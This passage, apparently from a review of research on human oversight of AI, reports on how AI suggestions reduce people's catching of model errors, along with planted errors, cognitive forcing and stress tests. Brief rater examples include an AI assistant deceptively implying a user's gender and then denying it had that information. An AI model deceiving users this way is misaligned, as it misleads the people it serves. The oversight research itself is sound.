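An AI's influence can also last when the AI is right. Corbett and Tangen (2026) recruited 375 people who firmly believed a popular misconception about psychology. Some discussed their misconception with an AI that tried to correct it, and others talked to an AI about something neutral. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also reanalysed this study and report that the first group still believed the misconception less two months later. The news study suggests that changing what people believe about one claim needn't make them better at judging the next one.

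Skills can improve too. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite an experiment by Lira and colleagues (2025) in which people who had practised writing with AI later wrote better without it. Riva and colleagues describe a trial in which 194 physics students learned more, in less time, from an AI tutor than from a lesson in class. Its designers based the tutor on active learning, in which students work things out for themselves. In another study, customer-support staff at a company kept some of the speed they had gained from an AI assistant when the system went down. The company had trained the assistant on its best staff's conversations, so the others may have picked up good answers from it.

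These cases don't contradict the experiments with fractions, since people seem to learn more from explanations than from finished answers. But the support staff learned from an assistant that was there to get work done, so learning doesn't always require a tutor. An AI that shows people good work may teach them if they go on to do similar work themselves.

The most relevant case for noticing errors is a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with 133 patent lawyers, which Riva and colleagues also describe. Some of the lawyers had an AI that helped them draft patents. While they had it, junior lawyers' drafts improved more than senior lawyers' drafts. Afterwards, all the lawyers marked up a document with corrections, without AI. On this task, having used the AI mainly helped the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed no gain on average. A firm that looked only at the drafts would have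 expected the juniors to have learned the most. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to tell what was good or bad in the AI's drafts and learn from it.

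## Checking answers with AI help

The medical students and patent lawyers had worked with an AI for a while before researchers tested them. But people can also catch fewer of an AI's errors as soon as they see its answer, before they have had time to get used to the AI. A long-term user would have missed some of the same errors on the first day, so adaptation can explain only the rest.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared people who worked alone with people who had AI help. Their 416 raters, recruited online, gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a plan. For each question, three raters answered alone, three with one kind of AI help, and three with another. The researchers used the most common answer in each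 group of three as the group's answer.

### Suggested answers and pre-filled steps

One kind of help showed the rater up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short argument for it. The answers came in random order and without the model's confidence in each, so that raters wouldn't just pick the one the model was most confident in.

The other kind divided the question into smaller steps. Gemini 3 Flash answered each step several times. If its answers mostly agreed, it filled in an answer that the rater could change. Otherwise, it left the step blank for the rater. The model then combined the steps into a final answer for the rater to review, or broke the unresolved parts down further.

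This should have directed people's effort to the parts where the model had low confidence. But on questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the steps and left no blanks in 86.5 percent of sessions, so those raters were mostly reviewing the model's work.

### Fewer corrections, almost the same average

On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, raters were right 36.7 percent of the time without help and 20.6 percent with its suggestions. On questions that Gemini got wrong, they were right 36.2 percent of the time without help and 21.8 percent with its pre-filled steps. On questions that the models got right, suggestions raised raters' accuracy by 7.3 points and pre-filled steps raised it by 11.5 points. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5 percent without help to 61.7 percent with suggestions and 64.5 percent with pre-filled steps.

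Sonnet alone was right 65.3 percent of the time, so it would make about 347 errors in 1,000 questions. The table shows how many of those questions the raters would get right.

| Questions | Raters alone | Raters with suggestions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 347 that Sonnet gets wrong | 127 | 71 | −56 |
| 653 that Sonnet gets right | 498 | 546 | +48 |
| All 1,000 | 625 | 617 | −8 |

The average in the bottom row barely changes with suggestions because it counts a lost correction and a gained agreement equally. Corrections matter more for oversight, since agreeing with an answer that Sonnet already had right leaves the final result no better than Sonnet's. With suggestions, raters corrected Sonnet's errors 44 percent less often.

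The average is even more misleading with pre-filled steps. Gemini would make about 366 errors in 1,000 questions. Raters would correct about 132 of those errors without help and about 80 with it, yet help would raise their total right answers from 625 to 645.

Unaided raters weren't especially good overseers either. They gave wrong answers to 155 of the 653 questions that Sonnet got right, so a company that always used their answers instead of Sonnet's would do worse. The raters' corrections are useful only if someone can distinguish those corrections from the raters' mistakes. Someone who always chose correctly between the raters' answers and Sonnet's would get 780 questions right if the raters worked alone, and 724 if they had suggestions.

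Nobody has found a reliable way to choose between the human's answer and the model's. Shi and colleagues tested 260 set-ups for choosing based on how confident each was. Even when they picked the best rule for each set-up after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than that of the better source alone. So the corrections lost because of the AI's help were mostly ones that nobody yet knows how to identify reliably.

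### Errors that raters and the model share

A second checker is most useful if they make different mistakes from the first. Shi and colleagues measure how far the mistakes overlap with

excess joint error = P(both wrong) − P(human wrong) × P(model wrong)

Without help, the raters and Sonnet were both wrong on 220 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors were unrelated, both would have been wrong on only about 130 (0.375 × 0.347 = 0.13), so the excess is 0.22 − 0.13 = 0.09. Some overlap is unavoidable because some questions are hard for everyone. With suggestions, both were wrong on 276 questions and the excess rose to 0.14.

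A second AI wouldn't have been a good substitute for the unaided raters, because the two models' errors were more alike. On the questions kept for testing, the correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and the raters' errors.

Raters often missed the right answer even when it was on the screen. When the suggestion Sonnet favoured was wrong but another was right, raters who chose a suggestion picked the right one only 11 percent of the time on questions about deception, and 16 percent on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. They couldn't see which suggestion Sonnet favoured, so the argument for it may have persuaded them. People may also tend to get these questions wrong anyway.

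In one case, an AI assistant had told a user that people of their demographic were "statistically less likely" to have eating disorders, which assumed that the user was male. When asked about the user's gender, it said it had no information. All three raters without AI help recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included the correct reading but favoured the reading that the reply was truthful, and two of the three raters who saw them judged it truthful. Shi and colleagues chose this case because the help had a large effect, so it isn't typical.

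### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people at random. The raters with help may therefore have differed from those without it. Each kind of help also came from only one model, so any difference between the kinds of help could be due to either the type of help or the model.

The models' standalone answers also weren't always the advice raters saw. On two sets of factual questions, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants couldn't. Raters may have received bad advice on questions that Sonnet got right with a search, or good advice on questions it got wrong. On one of these sets, suggestions lowered raters' accuracy by 26.3 points. On questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30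 points.

The drop in corrections isn't due only to the largest set of questions. When Shi and colleagues weighted all eight sets equally and counted each rater separately, accuracy on the models' errors still fell by 12.6 points with suggestions and 10.8 points with pre-filled steps, with margins of error of about 3 points.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found no such fall. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed raters the two likeliest answers from GPT-5-mini. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise was unreliable. But they tested this help only on the questions where the model was least confident. Raters working alone got 28 percent of those right, so there were fewer correct answers that the help could turn into wrong ones.

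People may also resist bad advice better if they commit to an answer first. *Beyond AI advice* combines ten datasets, and in some of them people judged each case alone before they saw the AI's view. When they were right and the AI wrongly disagreed, they kept their answer 80 percent of the time. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its answer only 34 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues' raters, by contrast, saw the help before they answered.

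### Almost nobody says "I don't know"

A person who can't tell whether an AI is right can still decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether people do this. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*. All of them could say that they didn't know, and some could also consult an AI. The researchers had chosen questions that this AI almost always got wrong.

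In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people with AI. In the second, which used stored AI answers, the rates were 44 and 3 percent. In the other three experiments, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know". In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

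| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Last | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Last | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the three unpaid groups, 27.5 percent of answers were correct without AI and 9.2 percent with it. Only the third experiment measured confidence. Among its unpaid participants, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

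To do well in these experiments, people with AI help would have had to ignore most of the AI's answers, because only two of the 18 stored answers (a green turtle and a white football kit) were at least partly right by the researchers' key. Someone who copied every answer would have scored about 6 to 11 percent, roughly what the unpaid groups with AI scored.

Paying for accuracy helped somewhat. People consulted the AI less often (on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in the fourth experiment) and gave more correct answers. They also said "I don't know" more often in the last two experiments, where every question came with a reminder of the payments. But by the figures in the table, paid participants with AI in the fourth experiment would still have lost about 36 cents each, compared with 3 cents for those without AI and nothing for anyone who said "I don't know" six times.

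Relying on the AI could have been sensible delegation even though its advice was usually wrong, because the participants had no way of knowing how bad it was. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it couldn't have been. But like the students with an always-wrong adviser and no feedback, the participants never learned whether the AI's answers were right. Under these payments, anyone who thinks an answer is more likely right than wrong should give it. The participants' mistake may have been to overestimate the AI. Newer models got many of the same questions right, and nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually good.

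### A shift in criterion more than a loss of perception

The main change was in the participants' criterion, meaning how much evidence they wanted before they answered. Eyesight and attention can't explain these results, because the film wasn't in front of them and the AI's answer contained no visible flaw. The effect of pay supports this explanation, since ten cents can make someone more cautious but can't restore a lost ability. However, some of the extra correct answers may have come from web searches, which the researchers didn't record.

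A lower criterion can't be the whole explanation. If people only became more willing to guess, they would answer more questions and should get at least as many right as before. These people got far fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers, or never tried to remember them, because the AI offered something else.

The raters in the safety study changed similarly, except that they became more reluctant to disagree with the model. On detailed plans for a household robot, their accuracy on unsafe plans fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with suggestions and to 84.9 percent with pre-filled steps, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. One would expect both changes if the raters had become more willing to approve any plan.

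The formulas from the first section give a rough estimate for all the questions together. A right answer counts as a catch if the model was wrong, and a wrong answer counts as a false alarm if the model was right.

| | Catches | False alarms | Discrimination d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 23.7% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| With Sonnet's suggestions | 20.6% | 16.4% | 0.16 | 0.90 |
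| Alone, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 22.4% | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| With Gemini's pre-filled steps | 21.8% | 10.9% | 0.45 | 1.01 |

The criterion rose a lot with both kinds of help. Discrimination stayed about the same with pre-filled steps but fell with suggestions, so the suggestions may also have made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. The calculation is approximate, because many questions had more than two possible answers and a rater could reject the model's error and still be wrong. But its result agrees with the word-puzzle experiment by Benk and Miller, in which AI recommendations changed people's criterion without reliably changing their discrimination.

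Raters can also go along with a model despite having doubts. In one case that Shi and colleagues describe, a trading agent told its manager about an insider tip, and the three unaided raters correctly judged that its report wasn't deceptive. All three raters with suggestions called it deceptive, as Sonnet did, but they were less confident than the unaided raters.

None of this required months of use, so researchers measuring adaptation should separate the effect of having help from the effect of using it for a long time. Suppose that a person without help catches 37 of 100 errors, a newcomer with help catches 21, and someone who has had the same help for six months catches 15. A researcher who compared only the long-term user with the unaided person would attribute the whole drop of 22 to six months of use, even though a drop of 16 was already present on the first day.

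The effect of help can also change for reasons other than adaptation to the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found in a fact-checking study that the kinds of help that steered raters most strongly towards the AI's view became harmful as the raters improved with practice, because following the AI was then more likely to make their answers worse.

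## Oversight designs that keep errors noticeable

An employer can change the work to make an AI's errors easier to notice, but the right change depends on whether people aren't looking, don't perceive the errors or lack the skill to recognise them.

### Fake bombs in airport X-rays

Airport security screeners search X-ray images for bombs and guns that are almost never there. To keep them attentive, many airports use threat image projection, in which a computer inserts a recorded image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the threat was a fake. If it was, the screener examines the X-ray again without it. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag. Screeners are also told immediately when they miss a fake.

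Showing screeners fake threats mainly helps those who have stopped looking, because threats become less rare and screeners regularly learn how they are doing. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to smuggle prohibited items in their bags. Screeners passed 79 percent of those tests. The odds of passing rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's catch rate on fakes. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the smuggled items, so someone who catches 90 percent of fakes will probably catch less than 90 percent of real bombs.

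The fakes are therefore a useful measure of detection. It is less certain that they improve it, because the airport had no comparison group that worked without them. Catch rates on fakes rose over the four years, but screeners may just have come to recognise the images. More direct evidence comes from the laboratory, where bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones but also caused more false alarms. The airport data can't show whether the fakes caused more false alarms too, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid.

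It also takes many fakes to compare individual screeners. Reliability is the share of the differences between their scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the first half-year, 93 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison of groups. A decision about one person, such as whether they need retraining, requires a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 159 fakes. By the last half-year, reaching the same two levels took 189 and 324 fakes, because most screeners were catching nearly all the fakes and their scores hardly differed.

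Some fakes are also too easy to spot. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images from an airport. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. Bombs at odd angles were easier to detect, but the effect was small. The researchers estimate that without them, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 percent instead of 11.7.

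Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see only fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the computer indicates that it contains no fake, so they recommend keeping the covert tests.

### Planting errors in an assistant's work

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 outputs a day from an AI assistant that makes one error in 200. In 20 working days, the assistant will make about 10 errors. If the employer plants an error in five outputs a day, there will be another 100, and the employer will know where they all are. The 95 percent margin of error on a catch rate h, measured from n errors, is roughly

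1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n)

| Errors in 20 days | Number | Margin of error on a 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own | 10 | 30 points |
| Planted | 100 | 10 points |

The assistant's own errors are even less useful than the table suggests for measuring the share of errors a reviewer catches, because nobody has a list of the ones the reviewer missed. With 100 planted errors a month, the employer could also detect a fall of about 14 percentage points in that share from one month to the next. Such a fall might be due to adaptation or to a harder batch of planted errors.

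Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure, because it makes faults more common. In this example, the share of faulty outputs rises from 0.5 to about 5.5 percent. The code reviewer from earlier sections has a d′ of 2.1 and considers a missed fault as bad as a false alarm. By the formula for the best criterion, she would catch about 7 percent of faults at the lower rate and 38 percent at the higher one. Over the 20 days, she would catch about three more of the assistant's 10 errors and raise about 15 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least five times as bad as a false alarm. If the employer stopped planting errors, her catch rate should fall again.

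Someone also has to write realistic errors and remove any that the reviewer misses before anyone uses the output. If the reviewer catches 60 percent, that means 40 removals a month. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that the models found them easily. Making good ones required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. A table with a missing row, for example, looks more normal than one with a nonsensical entry.

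*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of planted errors in AI output, analysed the work of 917 students on a beginners' programming course. The students described a task in words, and an AI wrote the code. If the code passed hidden tests, the platform tried to replace it with a version containing a small bug, such as a counter that went up by two instead of one. The instructions warned students that the AI was likely to make mistakes.

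When the first code students received had a planted bug, they edited it directly 68 percent of the time, and 92 percent of those edits led to working code before they asked the AI again. When the AI's first code had a bug of its own, students edited it 45 percent of the time and fixed it in 63 percent of those cases. Planted bugs were always one small change away from correct code, so the comparison doesn't show that planting bugs made students better at repairs.

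More importantly, the tests told students when the code was wrong, so the study shows that they could repair a fault they knew about, but not that they would have noticed it on their own. The study also had no group without planted bugs and no later test of whether the practice helped. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a system closer to the airport's, in which a chatbot sometimes gave students fluent but wrong answers with no sign that they were wrong. But it did so only when a student had set up the chatbot poorly, so students who met more errors may already have differed from the rest.

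American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (2026) reports a consultant's advice that companies plant errors in AI output and share the results anonymously with the team. No published trial seems to have tested yet whether this helps employees catch more of an assistant's real errors. In the test described earlier, Anthropic planted a dangerous command and measured how often testers missed it, but didn't test whether planting errors makes people better at catching them.

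Planted errors might help with perception too, if the feedback shows each faulty output beside a correct one. However, people will learn only about the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise autonomous agents while they are running, because reviewing the finished work doesn't reliably catch their mistakes.

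### Regular work without the AI

Unaided practice is the obvious remedy for fading skill. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that people become less independent of a machine with exposure to it. It recommends regular unaided work, planted errors, and having people make their own judgements before they see the AI's answer. The paper bases its argument on earlier research and does not test such a programme.

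The earlier evidence on periods of unaided work is mixed. Ten minutes of manual control temporarily restored monitoring in the flight simulator, but that probably had more to do with attention than skill. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days, yet they found fewer adenomas on those days than before the AI was introduced. If the AI caused the fall, unaided days weren't enough to prevent it, at least without feedback on what the doctors had missed.

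If a task takes 30 minutes without the AI and 10 with it, doing one task in ten without it raises the average time per task by 20 percent, from 10 minutes to 12. People may also do worse on the unaided tasks, which matters if the work involves patients. An employer can avoid that risk by having people practise on old cases with known answers, which also shows whether they still have the skill.

### Answering before the AI does

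A person who must record an answer before seeing the AI's has to look at the case and can't take the AI's answer as a starting point. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion.

| Answers | Right alone | Right after seeing the AI's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 486 where the AI was wrong | 203 | 128 |
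| 1,674 where the AI was right | 1,193 | 1,331 |
| All 2,160 | 1,396 | 1,459 |

When the AI was wrong, people abandoned 94 of their 203 right answers and corrected only 19 of their wrong ones. So people can still give up a right answer after committing to it, as they also did in the art and dermatology studies that Liu reanalysed. None of these comparisons shows whether people would have done even worse if they had seen the AI's answer first.

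The record of the first answer is useful even if the person changes their mind. In this experiment, only the person's first answer was right in 203 cases and only the AI's was right in 481, so the two disagreed in at least 684. If an employer had sent every disagreement to a second reviewer who always chose correctly, the process would have caught 203 of the AI's errors instead of 128. The second reviewer would have had to check about a third of all cases, though, and a real one would sometimes choose wrongly.

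The main drawback is that the person does much of the work the AI was meant to save. An employer could limit this by asking people to answer before seeing the AI's answer only on a random sample of cases, or to give only part of an answer. The user whose assistant drops the last row of a table could write down the expected number of rows before opening the copy. A similar check is harder to do for a long report.

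People's first answers also become less independent if they have learned to make the same mistakes as the AI, as the medical students did. The person and the AI then agree on the wrong answer, so no disagreement prompts anyone to check it.

A lighter version shows advice only when people ask for it. Liu cites a 2025 study by Nair and colleagues in which misleading advice influenced people less when they had requested it than when they had not.

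### Finding out what was right

Outcome feedback helps people who misjudge how reliable an assistant is, and over time it may also teach them to recognise its faults. It made a large difference to the students with an always-wrong adviser, and programmers caught more silent defects after seeing their first results. But someone has to establish the right answer before giving feedback, and finding rare errors this way takes many checks. If an assistant errs once in 200 outputs, a colleague who rechecks 100 random outputs a month will find about one error every two months.

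Relying on complaints takes less work, but users then learn only about errors that cause visible trouble. Rechecking cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's should find more errors per hour. It will still miss errors that the user and the AI both make, so some random checks remain necessary.

A running score may not be enough either. One group in Chen and colleagues' experiment saw a chart of their own accuracy and the AI's over time, and their answers didn't become reliably more accurate. The group had only 18 people, so this is weak evidence that a running score doesn't help. People may also need to know which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong, because they can't tell from an overall score which answers to check.

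### Prompts that force people to think

Interface designers use the term "cognitive forcing" for anything that interrupts people before they accept an AI's answer, such as making them answer first, making the AI's answer harder to reach, or asking them questions about it. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing reduced people's reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than explanations did, but people disliked the designs that worked best. De Jong (2026) writes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that the benefit was also greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may have needed the help least.

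Newer results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, questions the AI wrote to make people reflect didn't reliably improve accuracy.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions. Another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

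Participants who were asked about assumptions accepted faulty drafts less often than those who were asked about changed steps. They didn't do reliably better than participants who got no prompt, although Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions work best. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the unprompted group.

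The researchers may have caused this contradiction by accidentally modelling inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. The adjusted analysis ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order to the raw results, and it also reverses which tasks were easier. If they did make this mistake, the questions about assumptions helped. Until someone checks, the experiment is poor evidence for or against those questions.

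Prompts to reflect may stop working with repeated use. De Jong points out that researchers have tested them mostly in single sessions, and that people may learn to answer them without thinking, just as they dismiss familiar warnings. People who reflect only when prompted may also lose the habit of reflecting on their own. At 100 outputs a day, a 30-second prompt on each takes 50 minutes, and a busy team will be tempted to save that time.

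Making answers quicker to check may work better than making people pause. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an easier check is worthwhile at a lower error rate. If the assistant displayed the number of rows in the original table and in its copy, the user could spot the missing row in a second.

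### Testing an interface with a worse AI

An employer choosing between these designs could compare how people cope when the AI deteriorates. Liu proposes a stress test for this. The tester measures people's performance, makes the AI worse in a planned way, and then tracks how much performance drops and whether it recovers. If q₀ is performance beforehand and q is performance at a later point, then

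p = q / q₀

The deepest loss, D, is 1 minus the lowest value of p. Functional resilience, FR, is 1 minus the average shortfall of p below 1 over the period after the change. In the chess experiment, p fell to 0.30 just after the change and then rose to 0.47, which gives D = 0.70 and FR = 0.39.

These measures can mislead when someone uses them alone. The table compares two made-up interfaces with having no AI at all.

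| | Accuracy with a good AI | Just after it gets worse | Later | D | FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface A | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Interface B | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| No AI | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

Working without AI earns a perfect resilience score because there is no benefit from AI to lose, so Liu requires testers to also report performance with a good AI. Interface B looks more resilient than A, but A gives better average accuracy unless the AI is in its bad state more than two thirds of the time. B could still be the better choice if errors during the bad state are especially harmful.

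Liu also used this approach to examine a tutorial that He and colleagues tested in 2023 with 249 people solving logic problems. Among people who had misjudged their own performance, the tutorial group's self-assessments became about a third more accurate. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, because people who make unusually large errors tend to make smaller ones next time. On problems where the AI was wrong, the tutorial changed accuracy by −1.4 percentage points (confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0). So people can learn to judge themselves better without being better protected from wrong advice, although the data don't rule out a modest benefit.

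Most stress tests will have to use simulated work, because nobody should, for example, secretly make a hospital's AI worse to see what its doctors do. In a simulation, people may be more alert than usual or care less about the result.

### Three months of reading chat logs

Most of these designs assume that the overseer will keep making an effort. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Each week, besides teaching, the tutors had to read at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

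The workload was manageable and the tutors had plenty of freedom, but they found the work repetitive and compared it to a chore. They also couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything, and for the first two months it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before using it. The tutors brought up the oversight task less often in their weekly meetings as the course went on.

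In week 9, the researchers revised the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' feedback and added several features to the interface. The tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to read, and a page where they could share interesting ones with each other. They also valued comments on their feedback but wanted them more often. They still doubted whether the work mattered, and Faas and colleagues think no interface can fix that problem. Overseers need to see that the system changes in response to what they report.

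Tutors who use the filter to pick the most interesting conversations will stay engaged for longer, but errors in dull conversations may go unread. An employer could let people choose some of their cases and assign the rest at random.

The tutors also disagreed about what counted as an error. One noticed criticising something in one conversation and wanting the opposite in another, and several asked for a common standard. Without one, nobody can calculate a catch rate or decide which errors to plant. Faas and colleagues argue that the organisation has to set the standard, because otherwise the decision falls to whoever is reviewing.

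The study didn't measure how many errors the tutors missed, and eight tutors on one course can't represent everyone who oversees an AI. But it suggests that people who are able to spot errors may still stop looking for them because they reasonably conclude that finding them makes no difference.

### Is awareness enough?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for grading students or selecting job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

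The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as grading and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. With that delay in force, Article 14 would not yet bind anyone in late 2026; otherwise, it would already apply to grading and hiring.

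Making people aware of the problem probably won't be enough to solve it. People in the flight simulator and the coding-agent experiment still missed many errors after being warned, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that training didn't prevent automation bias either. People might check more often for a while after a warning, but it can't restore a skill or make a familiar fault stand out.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than awareness of automation bias, since the oversight as a whole has to be effective. But it doesn't set a minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch, or require anyone to measure that share. A developer could respond to the clause on automation bias with an on-screen notice and still not know how many errors the overseers miss.
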